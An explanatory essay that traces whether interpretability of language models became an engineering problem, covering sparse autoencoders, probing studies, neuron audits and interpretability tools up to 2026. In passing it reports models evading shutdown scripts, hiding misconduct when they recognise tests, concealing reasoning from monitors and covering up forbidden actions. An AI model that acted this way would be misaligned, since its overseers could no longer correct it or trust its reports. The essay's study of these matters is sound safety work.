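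The penalty also makes the copy slightly inaccurate. Lowering the legal language feature from 5 units to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the loss falls. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Later designs reduced this bias, but none copied a large model's activations exactly.

Anthropic had also tried training models without superposition, but their neurons still mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues show why with a single neuron that is either on or off. In their example, four contexts are equally common and each has its own correct next word. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 in that context but only 1/3 in the other three, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.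 If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the probability is 1/2 in all four, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favours the neuron with the mixed meaning because its loss is lower.

### The experiment of October 2023

Bricken and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a very small language model, a Transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion sets of activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were almost never active.

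Some of the features responded mainly to one kind of text. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which one feature was active, and 98 per cent of the text on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages.

To check that these weren't just the best examples, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak responses as well as strong ones, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if a rater sees only the text that activates it most. The median score was 12 for features, where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, the score he gave when he couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

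The ratings are weak evidence because they came from one person, who had also worked on the paper. But the gap between features and neurons was very wide, and features also did better in a test with Anthropic's Claude model. Claude wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to predict which words each feature or neuron made more likely. Its predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

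The researchers were much less sure how much of the model they had explained. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model's predictions got worse by 21 per cent as much as they would have if the layer had been removed. The largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5 per cent. But the researchers warned that each further gain might take many more features, and that not every feature in the dictionary had a clear meaning.

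Bricken and colleagues also couldn't say how many features there were to find. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, and larger dictionaries had even more. They conjectured that a fixed set of true features lay behind this splitting, but they had no satisfactory numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

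### The claim and its target

Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, it felt the "next primary obstacle" to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the research, said much the same on social media. A year earlier, superposition had been his main reason to fear that the field would reach a dead end. He now considered it "primarily an engineering problem", still hard but with less fundamental risk.

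According to the announcement, the next challenge was to scale the method from the small model to frontier models, the most capable of their time. The larger purpose was to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside" and so make models safer. The target can therefore be read narrowly, as scaling the autoencoder, or broadly, as interpreting a large model well enough to rely on the findings. An informed reader would probably have read it broadly, since the sentence is about interpreting large language models rather than training large autoencoders.

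Anthropic also worded its claim carefully. It called the obstacle "primary", which leaves room for lesser scientific ones, and wrote "we feel", which marks the claim as a judgement. Neither Anthropic nor Olah gave a date.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further. In a 2023 briefing to the US President and a later statement to the British Parliament, it said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions. The firm was arguing against safety rules for openly available models. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI.

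Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had told the US Senate the same thing but later conceded that it wasn't true. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

Anthropic had described the kind of work that remained, but Andreessen Horowitz said that none did, which was false when it was written. That error doesn't count against Anthropic's forecast, but it shows how quickly a qualified claim about a one-layer model could turn into advice to governments.

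### What scaling delivered

The narrow forecast held up well. In May 2024 Anthropic published dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its engineers later described some of the engineering work this took. For example, an autoencoder trains badly on activations in their original order, so they had to shuffle a dataset far too large for one computer's memory.

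Many of the features were more abstract than those in the small model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another for musical genres that express discontent in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers could also use features to change the model's behavior. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

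The next month, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that nothing broke when researchers scaled the method to frontier models. If Anthropic's target was only to make the autoencoder run at that size, known principles were enough.

In March 2025 Anthropic moved from single features to circuits, groups of features that work together. Its researchers built a simplified stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features to do much of the computing, then traced which features activated which others on a given prompt. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which together with the "capital" features lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered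 "Sacramento", so it was using the middle step to reach its answer.

Tracing worked less often than this example suggests. Anthropic said that tracing gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyze. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found only a small number of them by hand.

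Useful results didn't always need autoencoders either. In 2024, many models gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce examined the most active neurons in a small model and found many associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for these two, the model answered correctly. If Anyone Builds It calls this one of the field's more amazing feats, but points out that fixing the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

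### What the dictionaries left out

Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly the number of entries in the largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of those entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so he regards the 30 million as a small fraction of the total. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, which supports the view that much was missing.

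The autoencoders also copied the models' activations imperfectly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This is a serious problem for monitoring frontier models, because the abilities that set them apart from weaker models may depend on what the autoencoder fails to copy.

Larger dictionaries reduced the error but didn't remove it. Google DeepMind wrote that the error "shows no signs of going away", and found that bigger dictionaries picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in it. It's also hard to say how small the error has to be. Engineers can plan around a known tolerance, but nobody had a formula for converting an error of, say, 10 per cent into a chance of missing something dangerous.

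### A test against a simpler method

In a 2024 progress report, Google DeepMind listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders and doing more basic science on them. By early 2025 the team wanted to know whether this work was proving useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the ones an autoencoder finds, so the team tested whether the autoencoder's features helped with a practical task.

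In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The usual tool is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A sparse probe does the same with a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

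To make the task hard, the researchers combined some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks such as role play that get a model to ignore its rules. They also included some harmless prompts that contained harmful text but asked the model only to count the words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 of the same kind and 3,850 from other sources. The examples from other sources included jailbreaks and types of misleading harmless prompts that were not in the training data.

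The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, they did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

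The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. On familiar prompts, it did worse than a probe on the original activations by about 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts, it did worse by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the extra training. The copy had evidently lost information that mattered for the task.

The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of those that best separated the two groups was for question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the autoencoder contributed.

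One task can't settle whether a method is useful, and Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should have won. "Harmful intent" may be a loose human category that the model never stores as one feature. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and found that sparse probes did not reliably beat simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that work, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong rival method. The Smith and Kantamneni studies aren't independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

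DeepMind's team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool, but it thought the field had invested too much in them.

### Whether a model is made of nameable features

Lewis Smith, listed first on the DeepMind report, had raised a more basic doubt in 2024, speaking for himself. He accepted that networks represent many concepts as directions in their activations, which a lot of evidence supports. He questioned what he called the strong feature hypothesis, that a network's whole computation consists of such features and that people can understand each one by itself. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would explain the model, and completing it would be a matter of scale.

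Smith gave several reasons why the claim might be false. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matters to the calculation but doesn't stand for anything in the text. A network may have similar internal variables that make sense only to someone who already knows the procedure. A network may also follow a rule without storing it in one place. For example, a chess program can move its knights legally through the combined behavior of many small circuits, with no feature for the rule.

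A larger dictionary of features can even explain a network worse than a smaller one. If a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, a larger dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, and hide the simpler structure. In the extreme case, it could learn a separate feature for every example. It would then reproduce every example perfectly, using only one feature each time, but a reader would learn nothing about how the network works.

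This objection bears directly on Anthropic's claim, because whether a dictionary is the right kind of description is a scientific question, separate from the engineering work of building a larger one. Bricken and colleagues left that question open in 2023, taking no position on whether features were fundamental to a model or just a convenient way to describe it.

### The positions of 2025

In January 2025, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups published a review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote that the field's methods needed conceptual as well as practical improvements. Among other problems, they noted that autoencoders break a model's activations into parts, but not the mechanisms that produce them. Joshua Batson, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's 2023 paper, was a co-author, so the criticism no longer came only from outsiders.

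Amodei was far more hopeful. His essay describes the goal as a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this goal within five to ten years. He also gave a nearer goal for Anthropic, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Because that date is a company goal, missing it would not refute his longer-range forecast.

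His main evidence was the work on circuits and an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he admitted that there was still a gap between theory and practical value, and he credited his confidence to "multiple recent breakthroughs". That is a problem for the claim of 2023, because if circuit tracing was a breakthrough and the brain scan depends on it, some science still remained in October 2023. But circuit tracing could also count as invention, since it extends the sparse autoencoder and needed no new fact about networks to get started.

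In May 2025 Nanda explained why he no longer believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI. The tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because they have no correct answers to compare the results with. Models seem to combine some tidy structure with many messy rules of thumb. A capable model might also learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Above all, finding no sign of deception doesn't prove there is none, because even if researchers had explained 99 per cent of a model, the rest could still contain deception.

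Nanda didn't think watching a model's behaviour was reliable either, and wanted to use interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

On 1 December his team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on problems whose solutions it could test on current models, starting with the simplest methods. Google DeepMind gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misconduct in some safety tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness, using the difference in activations between a contrasting pair of prompts, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent. The method was much simpler than an autoencoder and worked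 at least as well. DeepMind's team considered whether the intervention itself had caused the misconduct, but did not think so.

In another case, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without having to examine its internals, and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the team made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

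Four days later, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can tell when it will stop working, rather than risk finding out too late. He also thinks the field can measure its progress. In one strict test, researchers write an explanation of each feature, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and replace the real activations with the predictions. They then check whether the model still performs as well. In another, they remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

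Gao reports that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging because researchers can measure improvement when scores have plenty of room to rise. Cost used to be another obstacle to testing. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting 100,000 features from their explanations would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. Cheaper computing makes such a test affordable without improving the explanations.

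Gao's best evidence of progress comes from small models. In 2022 researchers explained how a model predicts the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found had more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, which makes over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only in models trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing models. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018, as a step towards larger models, and concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

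A reader replied to Gao that fully understanding a large model is impossible, because the model contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, and any part left unexamined might overturn the explanation. If the reader is right, no amount of engineering will achieve full understanding, and researchers still have to work out what partial understanding can guarantee. If Gao is right, they first need better ways to simplify models and stricter ways to test explanations. Either way, the work remaining at the end of 2025 included a good deal of science.

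## Claims about interpretability in 2026, judged by the historical record

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers had made neural networks look harder to understand than they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and earlier helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI. He says researchers gave up on neurons because they misread their own evidence. If he is right, neural networks are mostly free of the tangling that sparse autoencoders were built to undo.

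### The case against superposition

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret hardly any of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata now attributes these results to the network's design and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network with now-standard design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

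He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. The small versions used broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But it comes from image networks, and the dispute is mainly about language models.

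Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its functions would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each direction a pole. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

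The new percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it checked only earlier words. The correction is reasonable, but a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things, so an explanation found this way needs to predict something new.

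### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire published such tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks on every pass. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Its predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on a few strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

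They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description as loose as "American states" would be enough to distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from most random text.

A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron would fire on each token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and replacing its activations with the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the researchers thought repairable. This resembles the test Leo Gao proposed for explanations, but it covered only strong activations. Replacing every neuron at once would be much harder, because the errors could add up. Tigges and colleagues also found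 that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Their sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

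For anyone trying to follow what a model is doing, the number of neurons kept matters more than the share. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer. In a model with 40 such layers, explaining a single token could involve 12,800 neurons, even if each had a clear name.

### From neurons to behaviour

Other researchers made roughly this objection to the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01 per cent of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

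Hilton's 0.01 per cent is about how a model works, while Cammarata's 90 per cent is about what its neurons respond to, so both can be roughly right. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on ten neurons, and 3 per cent of all neurons are unexplained. If the ten were a random sample, the chance that all of them were unexplained would be 0.03¹⁰, less than one in a trillion, so an investigator would almost certainly have a name for at least one. But the names might be "passwords", "later" and "send", all of which also appear in harmless work. The danger would lie in how the neurons combine, and Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that the importance of combinations was still an open question.

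Neurons are also only one part of a Transformer. Information passes between its layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space.

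One of her reasons is interference. In a list of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 100 other features are active at the same strength, their overlaps partly cancel, leaving noise of about √100/64, or 16 per cent of the strength of the feature being read. A network might still work with that much noise in one place, but using superposition everywhere would add more at every step.

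Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks neurons are already fairly tractable, but that the residual stream and attention will each need a different tool. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius, raises a more basic doubt, arguing that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is. If so, nobody can yet list the parts above the level of neurons that an explanation of complex behaviour would have to use.

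### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the programme behind the 2023 claim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models' thinking "at different levels of abstraction".

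His reasons are mostly about urgency. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading what it writes while working on a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

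The announcement is only weak evidence that the science was unfinished. A team that knew how to finish the job, but expected the engineering to take ten years, might also have put it aside to deal with this year's incidents. Suppose such a team would do so 40 per cent of the time, and a team stuck on a scientific problem would do so 60 per cent of the time. The announcement would then multiply the odds that science remained by only 1.5.

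Two details support the stronger reading. The team kept "basic science of model cognition and generalization" among its priorities, and a search for new levels of description would be odd if features had turned out to be the right level. But better evidence had been public for almost two years. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues 2025), which Lindsey co-authored, had called for conceptual improvements. Google DeepMind's similar change of strategy in 2025 was also better evidence, because it followed tests in which autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method.

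### Reading a model's unspoken steps

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is one of the methods that suit the new priorities. It is meant to show in words what a model is representing partway through its calculation. In its earlier work on circuits, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A good lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers, although the model writes only "Austin".

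A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number later in the network would change if any one number in a middle layer rose slightly. The sensitivities vary with the text, so researchers average the tables over many positions. This gives one fixed table for each layer, which they can use to turn the activations on a new text into a list of likely words.

A few bad positions can give the average the wrong sign. If two positions give a sensitivity of 2 and a third gives −10, the average is −2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts the activations into clusters and fits a separate table to each. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.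 They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

A lens of this kind works poorly for anything that has no word, such as an internal counter. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May, describe activations in whole sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

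When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers needed to confirm their case studies with independent methods, and did, because training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it on a benchmark that required them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately corrupted model.

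Both methods look more like inventions than discoveries. Sensitivity tables and autoencoders are old ideas, and researchers did not need a new principle of how networks work to build either tool. If tools like these eventually catch most dangerous behaviour, that would support the view that engineering was the main obstacle, though not the particular engineering Anthropic had in mind in 2023.

### The warning signs

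Cammarata describes the work ahead as "rapid normal science" on the network itself and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't say that only engineering remains. But by the standard used for the historical cases, labelling neurons and testing explanations of them is closer to measuring the corrosion of steel than to finding a new principle. His essay can therefore be read as a hopeful, hedged version of Anthropic's claim. Its target is less definite, but is interpreted in the table as a broad understanding of large models.

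| Sign | Anthropic, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration much smaller or easier than the target | Yes: a model with one layer | Yes: large models, but mostly one neuron at a time |
| No clear outside test of success | Yes | Yes |
| No quantitative model linking results so far to the target | Yes | Yes |
| An essential part never shown to work | Yes: explaining a large model's circuits | Yes: explaining how named neurons produce complex behaviour |
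| Open-ended conditions of use | Yes: anything a user may type | Yes: the same |
| Target later redefined | Yes, arguably, in 2026 | Too early to know |
| Money named as the only limit | No | No |
| Speaker needed funding | Yes | Yes |
| Informed insiders doubted the claim | Yes, by 2024 | Yes, at once |

Anthropic's claim shows the same signs as Musk's claim about driving and Dostert's about translation. Musk's held for a narrower target and Dostert's failed, so we can't use the signs to predict whether Anthropic's will hold. Cammarata's claim shows the same signs as the medical promises of 2000, but only because nobody has had time to redefine his target.

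The lack of a quantitative model is the most serious of these signs. Goodfire can measure what share of neurons have a clear description, but nobody can convert that share into a chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. The lack of an outside test is easier to fix. A contest like CASP would be enough, with one group planting faults in models and others trying to find them before the answers are published.

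There is also a commercial motive, though in the historical cases this was nearly useless as a sign of whether a claim would hold up. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore stands to gain if people believe the essay, but critics at rival companies have interests too.

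### How the claim of 2023 could be right for the wrong reason

Anthropic based its announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), on evidence that "there are better units of analysis than individual neurons". Cammarata denies that researchers needed better units. If he is right, Anthropic's stated reason for optimism was wrong, but its conclusion may still be true. Large models would have had interpretable parts all along, and the main obstacle to interpreting them could well have been the work of studying millions of neurons.

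A discovery made before the claim counts as known, so dates affect the score. Cammarata says recursive generalisation first appeared in a neglected part of a paper he co-wrote in 2021, two years before Anthropic's statement. If so, the key idea was already available. But hardly anyone believed it, and learning that a widely accepted explanation is false is a scientific result. A team that spent unlimited money on larger autoencoders might never have noticed that the explanation was false.

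The narrow reading of the 2023 claim, that engineers could scale the autoencoder to a frontier model, still counts as "held". The broad reading, that they could interpret such a model well enough to rely on the findings, is unresolved. Without Cammarata's work, the broad reading would be closer to "failed because science remained", since specialists can identify several gaps in their knowledge.

### Estimates for three targets

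Whether only engineering remains in December 2026 depends on what interpretability is supposed to achieve. Three targets are worth separating:

- Naming most components: short descriptions of most of a frontier model's neurons or features that correctly predict when each is active.
- Catching most serious problems: tools that find most dangerous tendencies in blind tests, including those that a model's written output doesn't reveal.
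- Certifying safety: a demonstration that a model has no dangerous tendency that any input could trigger.

The historical record gives a starting estimate of 45 per cent on the middling scoring, or odds of 5 to 6. Evidence about each target then adjusts these odds by a multiplier. The multipliers below are judgements, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

Planners can at least calculate the size of the job of naming components. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons. If an AI agent could describe one for ten cents, describing them all would cost about $160,000. Having a model of the job doubles the odds here, a modest adjustment because this sign rests on only nine cases. Goodfire's results on large open models are direct evidence that the approach works, so they triple the odds. Together, the two adjustments multiply the odds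 by 6, bringing them to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent.

For catching problems, the lack of a quantitative model halves the odds, and the audits that have already found hidden behaviour in commercial models raise them by half. Together these multiply the odds by 3/4, which gives an estimate of 38 per cent.

Certification also lacks a quantitative model, which halves the odds. Nobody has shown how to rule out a kind of behaviour in any large language model, which cuts the odds by a further factor of four, for a combined multiplier of 1/8. Amodei wrote in 2025 that without understanding a model's mechanisms, people struggle to predict harmful behaviours and therefore struggle to rule them out. Naming the mechanisms would help, but a certificate would also have to cover every way they could interact.

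| Target | Multiplier | From the strict rate (27 per cent) | From the middling rate (45 per cent) | From the generous rate (75 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming most components | 6 | 69 per cent | 83 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Catching most serious problems | 3/4 | 22 per cent | 38 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Certifying safety | 1/8 | 4 per cent | 9 per cent | 27 per cent |

These estimates concern whether known principles are enough, not when anyone will finish. The middling rate suits the first two targets because "most" already allows for an incomplete result. The strict rate suits certification because covering 92 per cent of a model's dangerous tendencies, the share of the sequence that the genome project covered, would not be enough to certify it. The resulting estimates are 83 and 38 per cent for the first two targets and 4 per cent for certification. The exact figures deserve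 little trust, but naming rates far higher than certifying from any starting point.

### Whether the historical cases are a fair comparison

The best argument against using these cases at all is that no earlier science had such a convenient object to study. A fusion researcher waits years for a machine and then measures its plasma imperfectly. With access to a neural network, a researcher can read every number in it, copy it a thousand times, change one neuron in each copy and run the same text through all of them. These experiments are exact and harm no one. Turchi attributed the success of electric rocket propulsion partly to quick testing, and networks allow much faster testing than rockets do.

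AI agents can also do the research. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", and Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to investigate and describe neurons. Agents can be copied, which none of the nine historical projects could do with its best technicians. If agents can also produce new ideas, the distinction between science and engineering matters less in practice. Funders care about the distinction because money buys construction more reliably than it buys discoveries. With good enough AI researchers, money might buy both reliably, and a project could reach its target quickly even if the claim that only engineering remained was false.

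This is a strong argument that research will go faster, but a weaker one that researchers already know enough, because complete access to the parts hasn't always led to an explanation. The builders of the 473-gene bacterium had access to every gene and still couldn't explain nearly a third of them. Agents may also be so good at finding plausible descriptions that faster research produces more descriptions without better tests of them.

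The models being studied also keep changing. The human genome didn't change during the decades laboratories spent sequencing it, nor did the Moon's gravity while NASA was building its rocket. But a company may replace a frontier model within months, before researchers have finished explaining it. If the new model differs only in size, they can repeat the work with more computing power, which is engineering. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a post by tsogt, goes further, arguing that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. Goodfire's finding that ordinary and mixture-of-experts models look similar inside is also encouraging.

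But some of the changes make the task harder. Larger models use more neurons for each token, and Mythos 5.2 does more of its reasoning without writing it down. A method that works on today's models may depend on behavior that later models lose, which is already true of monitors that read written reasoning. A new design could also store information in a form that current tools can't read, and researchers would need to discover how it works before they could scale anything up.
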